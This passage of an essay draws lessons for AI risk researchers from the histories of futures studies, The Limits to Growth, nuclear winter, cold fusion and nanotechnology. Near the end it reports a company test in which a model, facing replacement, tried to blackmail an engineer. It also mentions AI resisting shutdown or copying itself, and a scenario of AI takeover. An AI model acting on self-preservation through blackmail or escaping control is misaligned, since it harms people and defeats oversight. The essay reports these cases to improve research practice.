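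Scenarios also made it hard for futurists to show skill. A common method takes two uncertain factors, gives each two possible values and writes a story for each of the four combinations. If one story resembles what happens, an outsider cannot tell whether the writer understood the world or had just covered the main possibilities, so the outcome does little to help or harm the writer's reputation. A forecaster who says that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next June risks looking foolish but can build up a record. By writing scenarios, futurists avoided further failed prophecies but gave up evidence that might have impressed other scientists.

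They did not persuade the public either. Dator complained in 1996 that clients and voters still wanted certainty about the future or no information about it.

### Professional bodies and clients

The World Futures Studies Federation could have set standards for the field, but to keep its members together it agreed to promote future research in all its forms. *The Future of the World* (Andersson, 2018) describes shouting matches at its early conferences between people who wanted scientific prediction and people who wanted to create better futures. From 1973 the federation concentrated on training, bibliographies and registers of futurists, since the field had no agreed canon to teach.

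The compromise held the federation together, but it left members unable to say that anyone was doing the work badly. Strict neutrality was uglier in politics, where some futurists went on admiring the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who gave the keynote speech at a conference in Bucharest in 1985.

The Association of Professional Futurists later tried to define competence by publishing a model of the skills a futurist should have, such as scanning for signs of change and developing scenarios. A client can use the model to choose a consultant, but it only certifies that someone follows accepted procedures, and nobody has shown that following them helps people anticipate the future. Dator's own list of what a good futurist needs shows how hard it would be to set a standard. It includes the widest possible knowledge of the social sciences, natural sciences, law, philosophy and engineering,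 and he wondered whether anyone could meet it.

Futurists did much better as consultants. WATG's *Hawaii* (2016), a magazine feature, lists the European Commission, PepsiCo, IBM and the governments of Canada, Britain and Singapore among one Honolulu futurist's clients. Dator told the magazine that almost every nation had some foresight activity in its government. But a field can have this kind of influence and still have low scientific standing, as George Combe's success with prison officials showed. Clients also shape the work. The OECD, an organisation of rich countries, set up a futures project called Interfutures in 1975. *The future of the Western world* (Andersson, 2019) argues that the project was meant to produce an image of the future that could compete with radical proposals for reforming the world economy. Kristóf and Nováky report that much recent foresight work judges futures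 by profit and management goals.

### Keeping score

Unlike the scenario writers, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked for numerical forecasts. Starting in the 1980s, he collected about 82,000 probability estimates for definite outcomes from 284 experts who advised or commented on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average the experts did little better than random guessing and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. The experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than the others.

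Tetlock measured forecasters' accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a television pundit gives a 95% chance to each of a series of events, and 60% of them happen. The pundit scores 0.0025 for each event that happens and 0.9025 for each that doesn't, an average of 0.36, which is worse than always saying 50%. A colleague who says 60% for the same events averages 0.24. The confident tone that editors like can therefore lead to worse scores.

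From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. In the first year its forecasts scored about 60% better than the control group's, and after two years the agency dropped the competing university teams. The team found that some people were consistently better forecasters than others, and that short training and working in groups improved forecasts. Psychologists published these results in their ordinary journals. Tetlock's popular book *Superforecasting* came out in 2015, after the papers, and did not visibly harm his standing.

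Scoring was probably not the only reason for Tetlock's success. He already had a university chair, and he was asking about human judgement, which psychologists had studied for decades, so he did not need to persuade anyone that his subject existed. His questions also had answers within months, while Kahn and Toffler wrote about changes over decades. A futurist who made forecasts in 1970 for the year 2000 would have waited thirty years to score them.

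### Why the field's standing stayed low

It is unclear whether popular authors damaged the academic standing of futures studies. Critics in the 1980s complained of "pop futurism", and as late as 1995 a columnist called *The Third Wave* a "melange of pulp sociology, pop culture, and hot facts", according to The New Republic's *The futurist Alvin Toffler now belongs to the past*. But the United States, where the popular authors were most famous, had the first doctoral and master's programmes, and futurists were already arguing about method in the 1960s, before *Future Shock* appeared. Scholars in the field also rely little on Toffler. In *A Movement Matured*, Dayé (2023) counted the works cited in 500 articles. *Foundations of Futures Studies*, by the Yale sociologist Wendell Bell, had 98 citations, *Future Shock* had 18, and Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book on the year 2000 had 17. The popular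 books may have misled outsiders who read nothing else, but no survey of sociologists or economists from the 1970s shows whether this happened.

Failed predictions only partly explain the damage to futurists' reputation. Kristóf and Nováky say that the 1973 oil crisis also threw conventional economic forecasting into doubt. Economists kept their academic posts because they had other work to be judged by. A failed forecast did more damage to futurists because outsiders knew them mostly for their forecasts.

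The lack of an agreed method is a better explanation. Fergnani and Chermack blame the field's norms and beliefs for discouraging theories that later researchers could test and improve. *Theory of and within foresight*, a journal review, had also found only a weak link between mainstream foresight and scientific knowledge. Dayé found that futurists who work on different topics cite one another's literature freely, and he concluded that the field had matured without splitting into sects. But they have no body of results that everyone must know, since even the most cited work appeared in only about a fifth of the 500 articles he examined, and the next in about 8%.

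Clients probably made this worse. A consultant hired to run a workshop has little reason to test whether it improves decisions, and perhaps good reason not to. Hodgkinson, in *Why appealing to the virtues of scientific theory (and method) is necessary* (2021), says that people treat foresight experts as gurus, and doubts that appeals to scientific method will change practitioners' habits. However, he sees the same gap between academics and practitioners in applied psychology and management, and both fields have secure places in universities. Dependence on clients does not keep a field out of universities if enough of its members do research that clients haven't commissioned.

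Some futurists did not want the field to become academically respectable. Sardar feared that a respectable futures studies would help the West to dominate other cultures, as he thought anthropology and development studies had done. He argued that scholars would cite their friends, edit the journals and compile the reading lists from which newcomers learn whom they must read. He pointed to a new UNESCO guide whose four bibliographies contained one entry by a non-Western writer. Thirty years later Dayé found non-Western authors prominent among the most cited, including Sardar, whose complaint had become one of the field's standard works. This does not prove Sardar wrong, because the field never gained the respectability he feared. Some futurists still share his suspicion. When Fergnani and Chermack asked for more scientific theory, Cairns (2021) replied with *Resistance to hegemony in theorising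 scenario methods*, which he called a manifesto. Minkkinen's *Rigor and diversity in the futures field* (2021), however, welcomed the call for rigour.

### What AI risk researchers can use

A bestseller can attract students to courses and lead a government to open offices without persuading researchers in neighbouring departments, and the next government can close those offices. AI risk researchers who count their own institutes, forums and fellowships as signs of acceptance would repeat the mistake in the claim about the 1960s. A paper accepted at a machine learning conference, or a citation from someone with no stake in the field, is stronger evidence.

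A new name is likely to impress officials more than professors. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on crime and national security. The change may protect the institute's budget, but it won't persuade a computer scientist who thinks the field's methods are weak.

AI researchers are in a better position than the futurists of 1970 to test their forecasts, because the systems they worry about already exist and change quickly. They can predict which tasks a model will manage by a given date, or how often it will deceive its testers, and find out within a year whether they were right. A 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, which Tetlock helped to run, included such questions. Forecasters with strong records gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and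 specialists gave about 9%. AI systems did so in July 2025, which gives the two groups Brier scores of about 0.96 and 0.83, where 1 is the worst possible score. The specialists were closer, but a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Critics can check these results without relying on anyone's account of the field.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes cannot test the main claim. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it, and a few years of accurate short-term forecasts do not prove that a forecaster can predict events thirty years ahead. Researchers can, however, assign dates and probabilities to earlier steps in the argument for catastrophe, such as an AI system resisting shutdown outside a laboratory or copying itself without permission. They can still write scenarios to explain how the steps might fit together. If they also publish the dated forecasts,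 sceptical colleagues can check them against events.

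## Choosing whether to publish the technical work before the publicity

To check a warning of catastrophe in advance, sceptics need the data and calculations behind it. *The Limits to Growth* reached the public in 1972, two and a half years before other scientists could read its calculations. For the first warnings of nuclear winter, in 1983, the gap was eight weeks.

### What the World3 model calculated

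The Club of Rome is an international group of scientists, managers and officials that first met in 1968. Its founder, the Fiat executive Aurelio Peccei, thought that pollution, hunger and population growth affected one another so strongly that nobody could solve them one at a time. In 1970 the MIT engineer Jay Forrester offered the club system dynamics, a method he had used to simulate factories and cities. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home from the club's meeting. His former student Dennis Meadows then led a team of 17 that expanded it into a computer model called World3.

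American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) compares a model like World3 to an oil refinery, with tanks, pipes and valves. World3's tanks hold people, farmland, industrial capital, minerals and fuels, and pollution. Births fill the population tank and deaths drain it, so at each step the computer adds the births since the last step and subtracts the deaths. Only 12 of the roughly 150 equations update a tank in this way, and 21 more set the flows. The others link the parts of the model. For example, more spending on services improves health care, which lengthens life and lowers the death rate. World3 needs about a dozen equations to connect that spending to the death rate. The team also had to supply more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

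The simulation runs from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in how the world works, industry grows until minerals and fuels become scarce. Industrial output then falls, followed by food and population. Doubling the initial resources lets industry grow larger, and pollution causes the collapse instead. The team avoided collapse in the model by holding population and industrial capital constant, a condition they called global equilibrium.

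### The launch at the Smithsonian

The team first presented its work to the club in 1971, and the members were unimpressed. Jørgen Randers, one of the modellers, recalls in the Club of Rome's *Jorgen Randers* (2025) that the biophysicist Donella Meadows, Dennis's wife, then offered to write a version people would understand while the others kept working on the models. This became *The Limits to Growth* (1972), with her as lead author. The book did not fully describe the equations and data, and referred readers to a technical report.

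The publisher, a new research organisation called Potomac Associates, hired a public relations firm. On 2 March 1972 the publisher launched *The Limits to Growth* at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington before 250 guests, with money from Xerox. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) notes that the team had promised the technical report "shortly". It came out more than two and a half years later, and nobody publicly explained the delay.

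The early launch was deliberate. Piccioni, a historian of the book's reception in Italy, says that Peccei wanted the message to work as a "shock treatment" and that the club timed the launch for two United Nations conferences that spring, on trade in Santiago and on the environment in Stockholm. The team wrote that politicians were making decisions every day that could not wait for perfect models. They called their own model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished", but said they did not expect further revisions to change their broad conclusions much. They had committed themselves to those conclusions before most scientists could examine the model.

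Randers thinks the book sold three to four million copies, while MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, repeats a figure of more than ten million.

### What the economists objected to

Henry Wallich, an economist at Yale, dismissed the book as "nonsense", and newspapers and magazines repeated the verdict. The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023) complains that such critics had never reviewed the model. That is true, but it was partly the team's own fault. Wilfred Beckerman used his inaugural lecture at University College London to attack the book. Other critics gave reasons, including the economists Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross (1972), who reviewed it in the New York Times within a month of the launch and made two objections that any reader could follow. World3 had no prices, so scarcity never led anyone to save a metal,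 look for more of it or use something else. It also let population and industry grow exponentially while capping what technology could do. Even in the optimistic runs, new technology could at most double resources, double crop yields and cut pollution from each source by three-quarters.

The outcome depends on the cap. If the use of a metal doubles every 20 years, doubling the reserves postpones exhaustion by 20 years at most, because in the 20 years after the original reserves would have run out, people would use at least as much as they had used since mining began. But if engineers also halve the metal needed for each product every 20 years, total use stays level and the reserves last far longer. Passell and colleagues said the best estimates showed technical progress growing exponentially, and that low resource prices gave little sign of coming shortages. They asked for evidence to the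 contrary.

A group of 13 researchers at the University of Sussex made the most careful critique. They invited Dennis and Donella Meadows to visit in July 1972, received technical reports from them and published a book of essays in 1973, later reissued as *Models of Doom*. They did not deny that physical limits exist, but they found little data behind many of the relationships in World3. When they added steady technical progress to every part of the model, its projected collapse was postponed indefinitely.

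In the reissued book, the MIT team accused the Sussex group of attacking a "straw man of perfection", since officials would use some model anyway, even if only a mental one. They also said that technology costs money, takes time and depends on political choices, so a modeller shouldn't assume that it will arrive when needed, and that a model with exponential technology built in naturally produces exponential growth. Each side's forecast therefore followed from its assumption about technology, and publishing the equations could not have settled which assumption was right. Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, thought the two sides were arguing over the wrong question, because nobody could deny that there are ultimate limits or prove that they are close.

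### Order of release, substance or interests

Forrester's *World Dynamics* came out with its equations in 1971, a year before *The Limits to Growth*, and described essentially the same model. According to Hecox, the public barely noticed it, but critics in scientific journals attacked nearly every aspect of it. The harshest academic review, by the economist William Nordhaus in 1973, was of *World Dynamics*, even though he had its equations.

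The comparison is imperfect, because Nordhaus might have ignored Forrester if *The Limits to Growth* hadn't been famous. Forrester had also published equations with little data to support them, so his critics could check his arithmetic more easily than his premises. Still, the comparison suggests that most economists would have rejected World3 even if the technical report had come first.

The early launch did harm of its own. Hecox reports that the first reactions at the Smithsonian rested on intuition and professional prejudice, and very few on a careful reading. Because the technical report was missing, critics could accuse the team of wanting publicity without scrutiny and of revising the model to forestall objections. Newspaper reviews were tailing off by mid-1972, so most people who had read about the book had stopped following the argument by the time the equations appeared. The delay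 lost the team its reputation for openness, and better assumptions in the model would not have restored it.

Some defenders of the book blame vested interests for the attacks on it. *New Truths Begin as Heresies* (Lane, 2019) describes the chemist Ugo Bardi's view that people who were attached to economic growth, or whose power depended on it, spread myths about the book. Bardi also finds it strange that the *Economic Journal* printed Nordhaus's attack while Forrester's reply appeared a year later in another journal. But there were business interests on both sides. Peccei worked for Fiat, a foundation linked to Volkswagen paid for the research, and Xerox paid for the launch. Nordhaus doesn't fit the theory well either. In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he credited the MIT team with trying to make vague ideas explicit and quantitative, and he later won a Nobel prize for building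 climate change into models of the economy. He seems to have objected to how Forrester modelled the world, not to the attempt to model it.

Interests may better explain why people kept misremembering the book. Many later critics said the collapse it predicted had not happened, but Purvis points out in *The Limits to Growth* that even the standard run continues smoothly into the early twenty-first century.

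### What later data showed

The physicist Graham Turner compared the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found a close match with one that ended in collapse. In *Update to limits to growth*, Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with newer data and four scenarios. The best fits were a run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) adjusts World3's parameters to fit recent data. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with higher peaks that come a few years later.

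These results are weaker support than they seem, because most of the scenarios look alike until growth stops. A match with decades of growth is therefore little evidence of whether a collapse will follow. The book also projected seven billion people by 2002, about eight years too early, although a Sussex author had expected the population to be even larger. Randers now says that the world will not run out of food or minerals and that the real danger is climate change. The economists were therefore largely right about resources, but the modellers were right that industrial growth would cause serious environmental damage.

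World3 has continued to receive some scientific study because the team eventually published its equations. Forty years later, a writer for American Scientist translated the program line by line into a modern language to see how its parts fitted together. He concluded that it was "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument", and contrasted it with climate models, which hundreds of researchers in competing groups build from carefully checked measurements. Lane, who works in system dynamics, cannot decide whether the studies were the best or the worst thing to happen to his field. They brought it more attention than it has had since, but left some of its members feeling that they alone understood the world and deserved a hearing.

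### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the ground for months or years. Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the possibility of dark skies in the journal *Ambio* in 1982. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues then calculated the cooling in a paper known as TTAPS, after their initials. Almost 100 scientists discussed the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. That month, the organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired a public relations agency, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985).

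On 30 October 1983 Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, and wrote that the extinction of the human species could not be ruled out. Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that Sagan opened his talk at the Washington conference the next day by wishing he had only a Halloween ghost story to tell. *Science* had accepted the TTAPS paper but did not print it until 23 December, 54 days after the *Parade* article.

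Those eight weeks did far less damage than the wait for the World3 report, because critics had the paper almost as soon as the argument began and could dispute the size of the effect. TTAPS had found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C, but its model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which would warm nearby land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much weaker cooling, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

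The size of the cooling mattered because Sagan had based a policy proposal on it. In a second article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), he argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger a nuclear winter. If the cooling was milder, that threshold was higher or perhaps did not exist. In March 1985 the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear war might freeze the world but saw no need to rethink its strategy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan told Congress that he would give the Pentagon's report a D as a student paper, and an assistant secretary of defence replied that he had not heard a word of science from Sagan.

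Organisers had closed the April meeting to the press and public to prevent sensational coverage. Sagan then refused to release the transcript, and a critic who interviewed participants reported that few of them called the reception cordial. Sagan's policy article nevertheless cited the endorsement of "a large number of scientists". Readers had no way to check that claim, even after December, when they could check the TTAPS calculations.

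In January 1991, before the Gulf War, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon and harvests. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the Gulf at midday and cooled it by several degrees, but most of it stayed low and rain washed it out. The predicted disruption in Asia did not happen, and Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. The fires were a poor test of nuclear winter because burning wells do not behave like a burning city, but Sagan had invited the comparison and opponents used it against him.

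Modelling of nuclear winter revived in 2007. In 2019 Coupe and colleagues returned to the TTAPS question with modern climate models and found severe cooling across both hemispheres that was worst two to three years after the war. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, also lists a satellite study of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017, which found that the smoke absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it and rose from about 12 kilometres to about 23, well above the weather. This supports the claim that sunlight can lift smoke that high, which the Kuwaiti smoke had seemed to contradict. But researchers at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, had disputed the severity of the effect in calculations published in 2018, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*.

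Congress asked the National Academies to assess the evidence, and their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties at every stage from the explosions to the harvests. For example, the amount of soot that stays aloft depends on how many cities burn, how much fuel each contains, how much of the fuel becomes soot and how much of the soot rises above the rain. If each of these four estimates could be twice or half the true value, multiplying them could give a total 16 times too high or too low. The panel recommended that rival modelling groups run the same cases and compare results.

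The publicity of 1983 did not stop climate scientists and a national panel from studying nuclear winter. There is little sign that it helped, though, since the revival of research came more than twenty years later and depended on better models.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989, the chemists Pons and Fleischmann claimed at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved room-temperature fusion. Their evidence was that a table-top cell of palladium and heavy water had produced more heat than any chemical reaction could. They were competing with a physicist at a nearby university, and their own university wanted the patents. Their paper came out a few weeks later but left out details that other laboratories needed. Chemists tried to copy the cell from news reports and faxed drafts, and physicists at MIT examined the radiation evidence in television footage.

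A few laboratories announced confirmations and then withdrew them, and by November a panel for the US Department of Energy had found no convincing evidence for cold fusion. Publishing the full details first would not have made the claim true, but it would have shortened the confusion and given other scientists less reason to suspect Pons and Fleischmann of hiding something. Critics of cold fusion could at least build their own cells within weeks. Nobody can run an experimental nuclear war or economic collapse, so critics of research on those subjects have little to check besides the published calculations.

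### When going public early makes sense

A warning has to come before the decision it is meant to influence. If the MIT team had waited for the technical report, they would have missed the Stockholm conference by more than two years. Sagan spoke as the United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe, and NTI's *When the People’s Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits his article with reaching ten million Americans and changing the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Publicity can also improve the science by provoking critics. Hecox thought the uproar over *The Limits to Growth* had sped up global modelling, and that this might have been worth the damage to the team's reputation.

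An early warning can also fail to influence government decisions. Elliot Richardson, a member of President Nixon's cabinet, praised the MIT study and commissioned his own investigation. By the time the investigation was finished, critics had badly damaged the study's reputation and Richardson had resigned over Watergate. Officials who are not scientists ask established experts in the subject whether to believe a warning, and in 1972 those experts were economists who could not examine the model.

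The MIT team and Sagan also had less need to choose between speed and documentation than it seemed. The MIT team had already written working papers and given drafts of the technical report to a few groups of critics. On the day of the launch, they could have offered the same drafts to anyone who asked, without missing the conference. Sagan could have waited about eight weeks and held his conference the week *Science* printed the paper. No decision due in that time required him to start in October.

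### How AI risk researchers release their work

Much AI risk research never goes through peer review, but preprints and web forum posts usually make the full argument public from the first day. Forum readers may find a mistake within hours. However, few established academics read the forums, so only a narrow range of people checks the work there.

Companies do not always publish the technical work before the publicity. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a fictional test in which its new model, Claude Opus 4, learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs the model tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. Anthropic said that it had built the scenario to leave the model few other options. The story made headlines at once, but the company did not publish a larger study of 16 models, with the code, until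 June. Outsiders could then rerun the test, change its wording and see how much the result depended on the set-up. When a company tests a model that it has not released, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment even with the code.

The closest parallel to *The Limits to Growth* is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors put online in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research, improve rapidly and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone. The New York Times covered it on the day of release, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, soon said he had read it. Like the MIT team, the group wrote vividly for the public and bypassed journals. Unlike them, it published its supporting forecasts on the same day, with code for its estimate of when AI would outperform the best human programmers.

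In June a physicist who writes under the name titotal used this material to attack the estimate. Part of the model assumed that each doubling in the length of task an AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. The second ten, which make the tasks about a thousand times longer, take only 11 months, whereas at a steady five months each they would take 50. The total can never exceed 50 months, however long the final task. As with the cap on technology in World3, the result depended heavily on one assumption, and titotal argued that the evidence for it was thin. The forecasters replied in public and accepted some corrections.

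A critic working alone used the released code to check the *AI 2027* forecast in less than three months. Readers of *The Limits to Growth* who wanted to check its model had to wait for the technical volume or know the team. Releasing the code early did not make the *AI 2027* forecast right, and most people who had read the newspaper story probably never heard of the corrections. The title also caused trouble, because the public remembered 2027 even though Kokotajlo already thought 2028 likelier when the scenario appeared.

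### What to have ready on the day

Before a press release goes out, the researchers should make these available to everyone:

1. The full technical report, even as a draft. A promise to publish it shortly is not a substitute.
2. The code, the data and a source for every number, with guesses marked as guesses.
3. The results under critics' assumptions. The MIT team could have shown a run with steady technical progress, and the *AI 2027* group a run with steady doublings, next to the headline result.
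4. Comments from outside experts, including hostile ones, with permission to print them. Nobody should cite the support of a closed meeting without a record of it.
5. A statement of which parts a journal has reviewed and which parts nobody outside the team has checked.
6. The observations that would count against the claim, and the events that would not test it. Sagan needed such a statement before Kuwait.
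7. For experiments on AI models, the prompts, the complete transcripts and a way for outsiders to run the test.
8. A public page for corrections, which the press release links to.

Some AI research is too dangerous to publish in full, such as a test that shows how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Before the announcement, the researchers can instead give the full work to a few independent specialists, including at least one who doubts the result, and then publish the specialists' names and conclusions with the announcement.

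## Dealing with established scientists in nanotechnology and cryonics

Unlike the *Limits to Growth* team and Carl Sagan, who already worked at leading universities when they went public, the founders of nanotechnology and cryonics were outsiders. They needed help from the established discipline closest to their own field, which could supply recruits, referees and research money. For nanotechnology that was chemistry. For cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, it was cryobiology, the study of living things at low temperatures. Chemists and cryobiologists turned them away.

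*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) compares scientists' rejection of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which had begun to fund research on AI risk, and he chose cases partly for their resemblance to that field in 2016. He found that advocates of both ideas had sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and had written dismissively about scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly assumed that it had brought in large grants. They then used boundary work to keep the newcomers out.

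Muehlhauser called these findings rough impressions. He said that both fields might have grown slowly because their central claims were doubtful, and that he was very uncertain whether their advocates' conduct had made much difference. He had also spent less time on these cases than on others, such as bioethics. Since both fields did badly, the comparison cannot show how many other fields prospered with similar conduct.

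### Drexler's assemblers

K. Eric Drexler took up molecular machines as a young engineer at MIT. In 1981 he argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people who learned to design proteins could use them to build machines the size of molecules, which could build better machines. He brought the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book's central proposal was the assembler, a machine that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where an engineer wanted. Assemblers could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler hoped they would repair cells and help people settle in space, but he warned that self-copying machines might consume the living world, a danger he named "grey goo".

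The historian Patrick McCray writes in *California Dreamin’* that Drexler's warmest supporters were programmers and entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley, who liked the idea of controlling atoms as they controlled bits. In 1986 Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute there to hold conferences and raise money. He made his detailed technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which was based on his MIT doctoral thesis. American publishers voted it the year's best book in computer science rather than chemistry.

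Chemists said little in public during these years. Before *Nanosystems* appeared, the journalist Simson Garfinkel, who had studied chemistry at MIT, raised chemical objections in the popular magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Its editors remarked that there had been no public criticism of the science until then.

By the late 1990s Drexler's standing was rising. In November 1998, twelve years after his popular book, eminent scientists were still willing to speak at his Foresight Institute's conference. The physicist Steven Chu, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, gave the main speech, and well-known chemists also spoke. According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), the meeting had "hit the scientific big time".

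### Smalley's objections and the federal programme

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a cage-shaped form of carbon. He became Drexler's leading critic and did the most to discredit him, although he had read Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it had started his own work in nanotechnology.

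Smalley argued that a tiny robot arm adding one atom to a growing structure would need a finger to control each neighbouring atom, because those atoms also shift as bonds break and form. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so there would be no room for them all. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and not come off. Both phrases appear in a November 1997 interview in the Los Angeles Times, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, almost certainly with Smalley, who described the people working on Drexler's idea as "a fan club".

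In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme to fund research at the scale of atoms and molecules. Three months later Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-copying machines could end humanity, and suggested that scientists give up some kinds of research. Smalley had campaigned for a national programme, and *MIT Technology Review* had introduced him as the director of a new $33 million centre whose hopes were not those of "the latest trendy 'futurist'". In September 2001 he published his objections in a *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Its subtitle asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never".

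Drexler's own organisation, the Foresight Institute, says that Smalley attacked because Joy's article had put government funding at risk. The Institute is hardly a neutral source, but Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, also reports that Smalley feared losing public support. However, Smalley had already raised his chemical objections in the 1997 interview, before both Joy's article and the federal programme. Concern about funding may explain why he published them in a large magazine in 2001, but it does not explain why he held them.

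### The exchange of 2003

Drexler replied with an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website. *Chemical and Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it in December 2003 with three further letters. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a proposal nobody had made. He argued that an assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do without fingers in living cells, rather than grip single atoms.

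Smalley responded to this comparison by arguing that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he had in mind that was as precise as an enzyme's but worked without water, which Smalley said chemists had sought for centuries without success.

Drexler answered by describing a factory in which computers would direct conveyors and positioning arms. These would keep molecules apart until the right moment and then press them together at the right angle. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecules involved would never meet. He said that suitable reactions could run millions of times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer, and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together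 usually gives the wrong reaction, because the right one requires many atoms to move in a coordinated way. He suspected that very few reactions would work.

The two men had now narrowed their quarrel to how many useful reactions work reliably when a machine brings the molecules together, a question that chemists could investigate. Neither proposed an experiment, but Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. Smalley wrote about a recent talk he had given to 700 schoolchildren near Houston. He had read 30 of their essays, and nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible. Most of those children were deeply worried. Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

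Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the editors of *Chemical and Engineering News* helped to create the conflict between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. Chemists trust the magazine because it is close to their journals, but its editors also want a wide readership, and Kaplan and Radin class it as para-scientific media. Drexler and Smalley each used it to define what should count as nanotechnology. The editors recruited both men to simplify a complex set of uncertainties into two opposed views, and the simplified version influenced policy and research agendas.

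Summarizing the exchange as one man saying yes and the other no leaves out two points on which Drexler and Smalley agreed in their letters. Drexler wrote that his factories would contain no swarms of roaming, self-copying robots, so both men agreed that nobody needed to build the swarms in the children's essays. They also agreed that fingers for handling single atoms would not work.

### Who received the money

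McCray reports that the scientists and officials who planned the federal initiative largely ignored Drexler. He thinks Drexler's fame and lack of laboratory research had already made him controversial. So many people now used "nanotechnology" for other work that Drexler renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". *The incredible shrinking man* (Regis, 2004), a *Wired* profile, described him as an industry outcast whom "big science" had shoved aside. Yet The New Atlantis (2004) reported that when lawmakers discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology, they were thinking of Drexler's machines, not stain-resistant trousers. His vision had helped win support for a programme that funded other people's research.

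In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), the physicist Richard Jones, who took part in these disputes, argues that semiconductor physicists, materials scientists and chemists who studied fine particles had been working at this scale for decades. When governments offered money for nanotechnology, these researchers had good reason to adopt the label. They already had their own leaders, and some had products to sell. Drexler had a doctorate but had never joined any of these communities. Jones therefore rejects the story that timid scientists stole Drexler's field. He adds that fear of grey goo gave mainstream scientists a strong incentive to call Drexler's vision impossible.

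Drexler wrote in 2003 that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, and The New Atlantis agreed that no critic had sustained a scientific case against it. Jones's explanation is that scientists had mostly not examined the details of Drexler's technical work. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the machines Drexler had proposed. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions they could carry out, or how fast and how accurately, and it recommended experiments. By then the National Nanotechnology Initiative was more than five years old and was funding other work.

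### How cryobiologists came to ban cryonicists

Robert Ettinger launched cryonics with a popular book, *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). After a client's legal death, technicians replace much of the blood with protective chemicals and store the body in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Freezing damages cells, and nobody knows how to repair the damage or revive a frozen person. Ettinger argued that future doctors might learn how, and that a frozen person could wait until then. About 250 people had entered storage by 2017.

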